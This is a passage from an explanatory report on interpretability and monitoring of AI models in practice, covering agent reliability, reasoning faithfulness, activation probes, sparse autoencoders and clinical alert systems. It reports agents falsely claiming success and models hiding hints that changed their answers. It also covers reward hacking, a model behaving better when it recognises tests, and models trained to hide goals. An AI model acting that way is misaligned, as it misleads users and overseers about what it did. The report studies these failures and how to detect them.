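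A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, raised other objections to an earlier draft. Equal weights make little sense for a bank that cares much more about harm than about variable costs. The confidence scores are the agent's own reports, which depend on how the question is worded. A language model judges the harm, and nobody has fully established how reliably it does so. The two benchmarks are general and include nothing from healthcare or law. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They add that they used one scaffold per benchmark and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in service.

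Consistency isn't always desirable either, since a team that uses an agent to suggest ideas would not want the same ones every time. A simple solution to the problem of weights is to stop combining the scores. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports each metric separately and recommends setting minimum results before the tests begin. This suits a validator better than a single number, because steady running costs shouldn't make up for charging customers the wrong amount.

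### Results for newer agents

Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied some of these metrics to five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which runs against the idea of a lag, although the formula left little room for any other result with only five models and success rates this high. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than guessing. Confidence was lower in runs with more tool errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether a run succeeded.

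For models released later in 2026, Sediqin and colleagues report that between 27% and 42% of Terminal-Bench tasks switched between pass and fail over five runs, depending on the agent. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes, 21 were on tasks it also failed at least once. Very capable agents can evidently still be inconsistent on hard tasks.

Newer versions show signs of improvement. The share of passes that survived all four checks rose from 47% for Claude Opus 5 to 57% for Opus 5.5, and from 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the samples are small, and the runs came from public leaderboard entries with different settings. Repeating tasks is also a noisy test. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated a set of professional tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result changed for 25% of 87 tasks in one campaign and 46% of 50 in another, under the same configuration.

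A team can apply the same idea without a benchmark by running 50 of its own past requests five times each in a test copy of its systems, then looking first at those with mixed results. How reliable the agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

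### Whether an agent's stated reasoning explains its actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace may include it. The model generates this text too, and it may leave out what actually affected the result. Readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its decision, because it seems to give a readable account of why the model did something, which feature attributions don't.

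Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint had an effect and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.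 A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion, which is worrying for customer service, where users often state what they want to hear.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a team that stores only the final answers will lose most of the acknowledgements.

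These percentages are all imprecise. Young applied three ways of classifying the same responses and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Part of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures may therefore come from the scoring. Mentioning a hint is also a low standard, since a model can do so in passing and still mislead readers about how much the hint mattered. The tests used exam questions with planted hints, while an agent in production makes a long series of decisions with no obvious hint to look for.

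Advani's customer-service conversations are closer to that setting. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. In the failed runs that Advani examined, the model reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking the database, and then reported that it had worked. This shows that a longer account of the reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate, though it is only one model, and the two Anthropic models had rates of 30% to 35%.

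Stated reasoning is still useful for debugging. If the agent in the Vortex Labs trace wrote that an empty search means the shop doesn't stock the brand, the engineer knows where to look and can confirm the error by replaying the step. If the stated reasoning is unfaithful, the engineer loses some time. Stated reasoning is much riskier as a final explanation. A lender that copied an agent's reasoning into a refusal notice could give the applicant a false reason, and a fluent argument may lead a case reviewer to accept a wrong answer, as happened in some of the experiments with written explanations.

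An engineer can test a stated reason like any other suspected cause. Suppose an airline's agent refuses a refund, and its reasoning cites the age of the booking. The engineer replays the case with a booking made an hour ago, several times because the output varies. If the agent still refuses, the age of the booking didn't decide the outcome. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did something similar to the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task, so a team would have to run the test on its own cases. A team with the model's weights could also examine its internal activations, but most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models and had only the text.

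## Using a model's internal activations in production

A language model leaves a trace of its work in its activations as well as in its written reasoning. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer of the network. These numbers are the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. A person can't read much from them directly, but a second program can learn to find patterns in them.

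### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. An engineer could build a linear probe, the simplest kind, like this:

1. Collect example requests and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Run the model on them and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle.
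3. Average the activations over all the tokens in a request, which leaves one list of numbers per request.
4. Fit a weight for each entry in the list, plus a constant, so that the weighted total is high for attacks and low for harmless requests.
5. Convert the total to a probability and choose a threshold, using examples that played no part in the fitting.

For a request with $n$ tokens, the probability is

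$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j+b\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. Suppose each list had only three entries, with averages of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5 with a constant of −1.5. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. A threshold of 50% would flag this request and a threshold of 90% would let it through. As with any confidence score, the engineer has to check the calibration before treating the 69% as a real probability.

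The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a few sums to each request.

### Probes in Gemini

The best-documented use in a live product is at Google DeepMind, which has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes.

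They compared several designs of probe with language models that had instructions to classify the same requests:

| | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack requests missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
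| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The last row uses a weighted measure in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking normal users. The row therefore doesn't mean that the selected probe is right 97% of the time.

The plain probe failed almost completely on long requests, which can run to about a million tokens. Training a probe on long examples solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so it works on long requests even though it was trained only on short examples. The choice of design affected the error far more than chance variation between training runs did. In a typical run, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the plain probe 6.4%, while picking the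 best of 100 runs usually reduced the error by about 0.3 percentage points.

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a cascade, which uses the probe's score for clear cases and sends only cases with middling scores to the language model. The merchant in the fraud experiments similarly sent only borderline orders to its analysts. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges for most of these comparisons overlap.

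A second check is useful because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million short requests are attacks. At the rates in the table, the selected probe would detect 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of the flagged requests would be attacks. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many customers, but having a language model reread them takes little compute.

These figures come from test requests, some synthetic, not from the live service. No method was best on every kind of request. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor, so the probes are one layer of protection among several.

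### Rewriting activations as a list of features

A linear probe can only look for a property that someone has already named and labelled. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find out what is in the activations without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

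$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $h$ is the original list and $z$ is the longer one. TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, to make the rebuilt list $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$.

Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, though it is different from the input features of earlier sections, such as vibration. To name a feature, a researcher looks at the texts that produce its highest values. If they all contain telephone numbers, the researcher might call it a telephone-number feature. These names are interpretations, and training does not ensure that a feature matches an idea a person would recognise.

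### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses sparse autoencoders to detect names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it can filter out these details before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known business use of sparse autoencoders to screen a language model's data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its staff wrote the account with Rakuten employees, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

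The system passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model only to supply activations. A sparse autoencoder turns the 4,096 activations for each token into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these features to label the token as personal data or not. The sparse autoencoder was trained on ordinary web text. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the classifier on invented messages, even though it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

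On real messages, the classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features found more of the personal data than probes that used the activations directly. It scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data found with the share of detections that are correct. When Goodfire simply asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, the score was 51%. Larger language models performed about as well as the probe but cost more, from 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini to 500 times for Claude Opus 4.1. (Goodfire's customer page gives the lower figure as 15.)

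The comparison between 51% and 96% favours the probe, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. Goodfire also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same task, which is a fairer comparison. It matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, did better when a partial match was enough, and used a considerably smaller model. For a company that wants to detect only personal data, the text classifier looks like the better choice.

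Goodfire replies that probes are easier to extend. A company that later wants to detect medical details and legal threats can add two probes to the same activations with almost no extra computation when running them, and without affecting the existing probes. With text classifiers, it would have to either retrain the existing one, which could make it worse, or run several. This argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it applies equally to probes that don't use a sparse autoencoder.

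The savings at Rakuten are much smaller than at Google because Rakuten has to run an extra model to get any activations at all. The same difference affects delay:

| Monitor | What has to run for each request | Likely delay | Accuracy in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the main model | A few sums on existing activations | Almost none | Close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on cyberattack requests |
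| Probe on a small extra model | The small model, then the probe | Short | Similar to large language models on personal data |
| Trained text classifier | The classifier | Short | Equal to or better than the extra-model probe on personal data |
| Prompted language model | A model that reads the text and writes a verdict | Longest, especially for large models | Slightly better than the selected probe on cyberattack requests |

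The delay column gives estimates based on how much computation has to run, not measured timings. Rakuten filters messages before its agents process them, so even a short delay holds up the reply.

Published accounts of later deployments are scarce. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. An operator whose agents claim refunds they never made would want similar probes. But this is a vendor's research result, and an operator would need to see it work on its own agents. Commercial interest in the field is growing. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

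### Where sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods

Rakuten's result was unusual. Earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, an open model, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They expected a probe built on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe, which can learn accidental patterns in the training data.

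Smith and colleagues found that linear probes on the model's original activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests, and outperformed probes on an autoencoder's features. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

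Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing for steering models. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, for example to make its answers more formal. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which simpler methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. An operator who wants formal answers can also ask for them in the prompt.

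Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a possible reason for these failures. They built artificial data from features they chose, so they knew what a sparse autoencoder should find. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, but it can score well on this measure even when most of its features are wrong. Artificial data may be easier or harder to untangle than a real model's activations, where nobody knows the true features or whether any exist.

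Goodfire suggests that Rakuten's case turned out differently because the invented messages differed greatly from the real ones, much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama handles less well, and the task was to label single tokens instead of whole requests. On English text alone, Goodfire's sparse autoencoders did not beat ordinary probes, so an ordinary probe is probably the better starting point for an English-language business.

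### Why some researchers continue

Smith and colleagues cut back their work on sparse autoencoders but didn't abandon it. In the same project, they had used the autoencoders' features to find a flaw in the training data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Fixing the data also helped the linear probes. They think they could have found the flaw by other means with more time.

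In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels consider it reasonable for researchers to work on better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if they have a promising idea, but warn against confusing this with believing that current SAEs are good.

In reply, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company's researchers take a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, look for features that were active in it, and use those features as probes on other conversations. This answers part of the criticism. Smith and colleagues tested whether features could detect something they had already defined and labelled. Linear probes have a natural advantage at that task, but they can't suggest what to look for.

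However, the method is laborious, because even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature values, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before computing the features. In one example, a model gave 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The usual features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version produced one related to wrong answers in number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less precise. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual features.

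Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its goals. For years it tried to explain models fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations have become more urgent.

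That is a good argument for trying to make such methods work, but the need for a tool isn't evidence that it is reliable. The change of goals is also a partial concession to the critics. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

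Others doubt that sparse autoencoders are necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most of a model's individual neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them.

### Detecting a property is not explaining an output

A probe's score of 95% for "cyberattack" classifies the request but doesn't explain why Gemini answered or refused it. The activations contain much information that may not affect a particular answer, so a probe can very accurately detect information the model didn't use. For example, a lender's probe might detect an applicant's sex from the activations without showing that the applicant's sex affected the decision.

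To find out whether information in a model's activations affects its output, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Nanda and colleagues. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which researchers could not have established with a probe alone.

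*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces something closer to a written explanation. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the list from the description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require the description to be faithful. The researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods, and anyone else who uses these descriptions should do the same.

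So far, operators have used internal activations for detection. Google and Rakuten both use a score to trigger an action, such as blocking a request or removing an address, and they can count the mistakes. Explanations from activations remain mostly a tool for researchers at the companies that build the models, even though concept-based methods and mechanistic interpretability are the two most common subjects in the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. An operator considering such an explanation could start by asking which decision it would improve, a test that Guo and colleagues have extended to mechanistic interpretability.

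### Who can read the activations

Google can put a probe in Gemini because it runs Gemini. A company that rents a closed model only sends and receives text, while the activations stay on the provider's computers. Most of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed therefore can't use probes on their main model.

Rakuten's arrangement solves part of the problem. Any company can run a small open model alongside a rented one and put probes on the open model. These probes work for properties of the text, such as whether a message contains an address, because both models process the same message. They are much less suited to properties of the rented model, such as whether an agent that reports a refund has internal signs of having failed to make it. Those signs, if they exist, are in the activations the company can't see.

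The lack of access also limits outside validators. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an experiment in which teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. The team with only ordinary customer access failed. In a later comparison, analysing sparse-autoencoder features and analysing the training data were among the most effective techniques. Customers normally get neither activations nor training data, so the missing activations may not be the only reason the team failed.

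A provider could give customers a probe's score with each answer. Customers could test the score on their own labelled cases without seeing the activations, but the provider would decide which properties to cover. A bank might want to know whether a reply amounts to financial advice, which matters less to a provider than cyberattacks do. The bank could ask the provider to train a probe for this, or switch to an open model and train one itself. It could also run a text classifier on the replies, which would require neither the provider's help nor a change of model.

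## Fitting the tools into daily operations

A bank that runs its own model can compute any explanation it wants, but it must still get that explanation to the right person in time for them to use it. More than a third of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had trouble fitting explanations into an existing workflow or system.

### One explanation request

Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks a card payment on Monday. On Thursday the customer complains, and a case reviewer opens the payment and clicks "Why was this blocked?" The software then has six things to do, and each can go wrong:

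1. Fetch the case. The explanation needs the inputs as they were on Monday. If one input is the number of payments in the past 24 hours and the software recalculates it on Thursday, the chart will describe a payment nobody made. An engineer may also have changed an input since then, for example from all payments to online payments only, and kept the old column name.
2. Load the model. The bank may have retrained it on Tuesday, and the new version might have let the payment through.
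3. Compute the explanation. This requires Monday's settings too, including the background sample and, for methods that use random samples, the random seed. Otherwise the reviewer could click twice and get two different top reasons.
4. Store the result. The stored copy contains the customer's data, so the bank's rules on access and deletion have to cover it.
5. Display it. A reason such as "six other customers disputed payments to this account" reveals something about other people. The reviewer may need to see it, but the customer probably shouldn't.
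6. Log what the reviewer did. Without a record of who opened the explanation and what they decided, the bank can't tell whether anyone uses it.

The first two faults are the worst because the software still draws a normal-looking chart when it has the wrong inputs or the wrong model. Operators can check for them easily by running the saved model on the saved inputs and comparing the result with Monday's recorded score. If the score was 0.91 on Monday and comes out as 0.34 on Thursday, the reviewer should get an error message instead of a chart.

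Someone also has to receive that error. In a large bank, one team may maintain the data, another the model and a third the reviewer's screen. Unless the bank has named an owner for the whole explanation, each team can reasonably assume that another team is responsible for the fault.

### What it costs to compute

With 20 inputs, exact Shapley values need an average output for each of 1,048,576 groups. If each run of the model takes 5 milliseconds and the runs happen one after another, the times are:

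| Method, for 20 inputs | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, 1 background record | 1,048,576 | 87 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values, 100 background records | 104,857,600 | 6 days |
| Estimated Shapley values | 2,000 | 10 seconds |
| Changing one input at a time | 21 | 0.1 seconds |

The 10-second estimate is also rougher than it looks. With 100 background records per group, 2,000 runs cover only 20 of the million groups.

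If the bank has a fifth of a second to approve or refuse a payment, a ten-second wait is fifty times too long. A doctor on a ward round has more time, but waiting ten seconds for each of 20 patients adds over three minutes to the round, and many doctors would stop using the tool. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on computer use which found that software has to respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought.

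The simplest solution for payments is to compute the explanation later. The shop only needs a yes or no, so the bank can save the inputs, answer the shop, and then compute explanations for the small share of payments that a person will review.

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids most of the computation. A tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point with a score. Many groups of inputs lead to the same end points, so instead of running the model separately for each group, TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and keeps count of how the groups divide at every question. The work grows roughly with the number of trees times the end points per tree times the square of the tree's depth. For 500 trees with 64 end points and a depth of 6, that is 500 × 64 × 36, or about 1.2 million simple steps, which take a few milliseconds. The values are exact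 for the chosen way of filling in missing inputs, but the software offers more than one, so the bank has to record which it used. TreeSHAP doesn't work for neural networks.

Batch computation means preparing explanations before anyone asks for them. A hospital with 1,500 beds might update every patient's risk once an hour. At 10 seconds per explanation, one processor would take over four hours to explain each hour's updates, so the hospital would need five processors to keep up. If it explained only the 20 or so patients a day who trigger an alert, one processor would need about three minutes a day.

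Caching means storing a result and showing it again to the next person who opens the same case. It doesn't help with new payments, and it can bring back the fault in step 2 if the software keeps showing explanations from a model the bank has replaced. Each stored result therefore needs the version number of the model that produced it.

The last row of the table is a different and cruder method. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its live use in TREWS, a sepsis alert system at Johns Hopkins hospitals. The software replaces one of the patient's values with the population average, records how much the predicted risk changes, and repeats this for each of the other values. This is quick, but it can miss inputs when either of two is enough to keep the risk high. If a fast pulse and low blood pressure are two such inputs, replacing only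 one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both look unimportant.

### A blueprint for explanation software

*X-SYS* is a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts that a kind of software needs and how they connect. It has five parts. The first is the screen the user sees, the second computes explanations, the third supplies numbered versions of the model, and the fourth stores the data, past results and their history. The fifth coordinates the others by passing on requests, checking permissions, caching results and keeping the log. Operators of high-risk systems in Europe will have to keep logs anyway. Because every request goes through the coordinating part, a team can add an explanation method or change the screen without rebuilding everything else.

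Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the plan with SemanticLens, a tool for exploring the internal components of image models. It does the slow work in advance, so a user who searches for "pasta" waits only for the search. Users can also turn a component up or down and see how a prediction changes. In one example, a model misclassified a picture of a melanoma, a skin cancer, because the word "regular" appeared on it. Switching off a component that responded to text restored the correct answer.

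This shows that one team could build one tool according to the plan. Labarta and colleagues didn't measure response times under load, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the plan helps designers or suits other fields. They also developed it partly from their experience with SemanticLens, so SemanticLens would be expected to fit. Computing results in advance is easy for image-model components, which stay the same until someone changes the model, but harder for a bank, which receives new payments all day. *X-SYS* is probably most useful as a checklist. A team that wants to let auditors compare two versions of a model, for example, can see that it will have to keep both versions and the data that goes with them.

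### Writing down what an explanation should do

Engineers need stated requirements before they can build software to meet them, and they find requirements for explanations hard to state. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* describes eight practitioners at Daimler Truck, mostly engineers, who tried nine established techniques for collecting, writing and checking requirements. They applied the techniques to Active Side Guard Assist, a real product that monitors the area beside a truck. The researchers asked them to think aloud and recorded where they got stuck.

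The participants got stuck almost immediately because they had no shared idea of what an explanation was. Each person's answer depended on their job. In brainstorming sessions, the conversation drifted towards performance and safety, which they already knew how to measure. When they wrote the requirements down, they couldn't see how to test them. By the checking stage, they were often discussing whether a sentence was clearly worded instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. Those who checked the requirements against the law had trouble with its abstract terms, and no lawyer was present.

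The results are preliminary and come from the first of three phases. Only two or three people tried each technique, so the study can't show which is best. It also didn't include a comparison with another vague quality, such as ease of use, which engineers might find just as hard to define.

An operator can write a testable requirement by naming a person and a decision. For the blocked payment, the bank could require that a reviewer sees the reasons within one second, that the reasons come from the model version that made the decision, and that reviewers who see them catch more wrongly blocked payments in a test than reviewers who don't. Ordinary software tests can check the first two requirements, but the third needs an experiment, and the explanation might well fail it, given the evidence from fraud analysts.

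### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Some hospitals have deployed models without relying much on explanations. Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The system's deep-learning model predicts whether a patient will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that interpretability was a low priority. Clinical leaders preferred a model whose alerts were more often right. Sepsis has many causes, but the treatment is largely the same for all of them, so a list of the inputs behind an alert would seldom have changed what the doctor did next.

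Duke put its effort into people and procedures instead. Earlier alerts had worn out the staff, so the new ones went to a rapid response team nurse who carried a tablet. The nurse phoned the emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk of it. Patients moved to the treatment list only after the doctor had independently reviewed the case and agreed.

Before the launch, the system ran silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold. They agreed to cap high-risk alerts at four an hour, the most one nurse could handle. Trainers took the nurses through a test version with invented patients, and covered how to diagnose sepsis and who was responsible for what. The nurses and emergency doctors had barely worked together before, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week for four weeks building relationships between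 them.

Hospital leaders and managers wanted statistical evidence, while frontline staff wanted evidence about individual patients. Respected clinicians recommended Sepsis Watch to their colleagues, and the developers stayed in the background. The team called it a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. That may have helped Sepsis Watch gain acceptance, but the omission seems odd when staff need to understand how a system might fail.

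One early problem was with the calling procedure rather than the model, so no explanation of the model's output would have fixed it. The nurse phoned a senior nurse at the department's intake desk, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team changed the procedure so that the bedside nurse got the call directly.

Sendak and colleagues estimate that all this took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four people working full-time for a year, without counting students and trainees. Much of that time went into infrastructure that Duke has since used for other models, but a small hospital may not be able to afford that much staff time.

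The system's results are less well documented than its launch. Sendak and colleagues give figures only for the period before the launch, when 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the department received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says that compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1, a national standard for sepsis treatment, has doubled since the launch. A rate of 51% can't double, so the institute must be using a different measure or starting point. Higher compliance also may not save lives. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* cites a systematic review that found no evidence linking compliance with SEP-1 to lower mortality.

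*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) later tested the model on data from emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. That kind of test is necessary before another hospital adopts the model, but it doesn't cover the phone calls, training and committees that came with the model at Duke.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

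TREWS sends its alerts straight to the staff treating the patient, through the electronic medical record. The alert page lists the patient's measurements, with a star beside those that contributed most to the risk. The doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until there is more information.

| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the alert first | A rapid response nurse | The patient's own doctor or nurse |
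| Explanation | Low priority | Stars beside the main measurements |
| Limit on alerts | Four high-risk alerts an hour | No alert until there is a sign of organ trouble |
| Who decides | The emergency doctor | The patient's doctor |

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed the sepsis alert system for two years at five hospitals. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of the visits in which the patient had sepsis. Staff entered an assessment of 89% of the alerts, and of 73% within three hours. Staff typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from comparable systems.

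Staff can respond to an alert and still judge it wrongly. They confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of those concerned patients who met the study's definition of sepsis when the researchers checked the records afterwards. The definition may have missed real cases, or the alert may have persuaded some doctors that patients had sepsis when they didn't. Staff also failed to confirm 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did meet the definition.

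Who responded depended more on experience with the system than on the patient's condition. Staff who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, and so were those who worked in the emergency department. Staff were less likely to respond promptly on days with many alerts. Among the patients with sepsis, staff dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night. They also dismissed more when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, although doctors may need the alert most in those cases.

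Interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals give little support to the idea that the stars account for the high response rate, although the adoption study suggests that context on the alert page may have helped. The interviewees told Henry and colleagues that they had little time for features such as the stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the hospital's old alert had. They didn't think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

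The information they did want was more like what the Dutch clinicians asked for. One emergency doctor wanted to see which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Others relied on a colleague's recommendation or on having watched the system deal with many patients. They could also ask the developers questions and have the alert adjusted.

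Clinicians especially valued being able to check an alert at the bedside. The developers had therefore designed TREWS to send an alert only after a measurable sign of organ trouble, which gave up some of the early warning a predictive model is supposed to provide. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from a clinical trial, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

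The interviewees had used the system for at least six months, at a hospital where it was already popular, and had agreed to take part. People also can't always tell what influences them. A trial that showed the stars on a random half of alerts would be a better test, and it would be inexpensive to run because the stars are just a mark on a page.

### Whether patients did better

When a doctor confirmed a TREWS sepsis alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when staff dismissed the alert or didn't evaluate it. Much of that difference would be expected even without an alert, because a doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics. When staff evaluated the alert promptly, whether they confirmed or dismissed it, the order came 1.12 hours sooner than when they evaluated it late or not at all. This comparison is fairer, but a busy or understaffed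 ward might be slow both to evaluate alerts and to order antibiotics.

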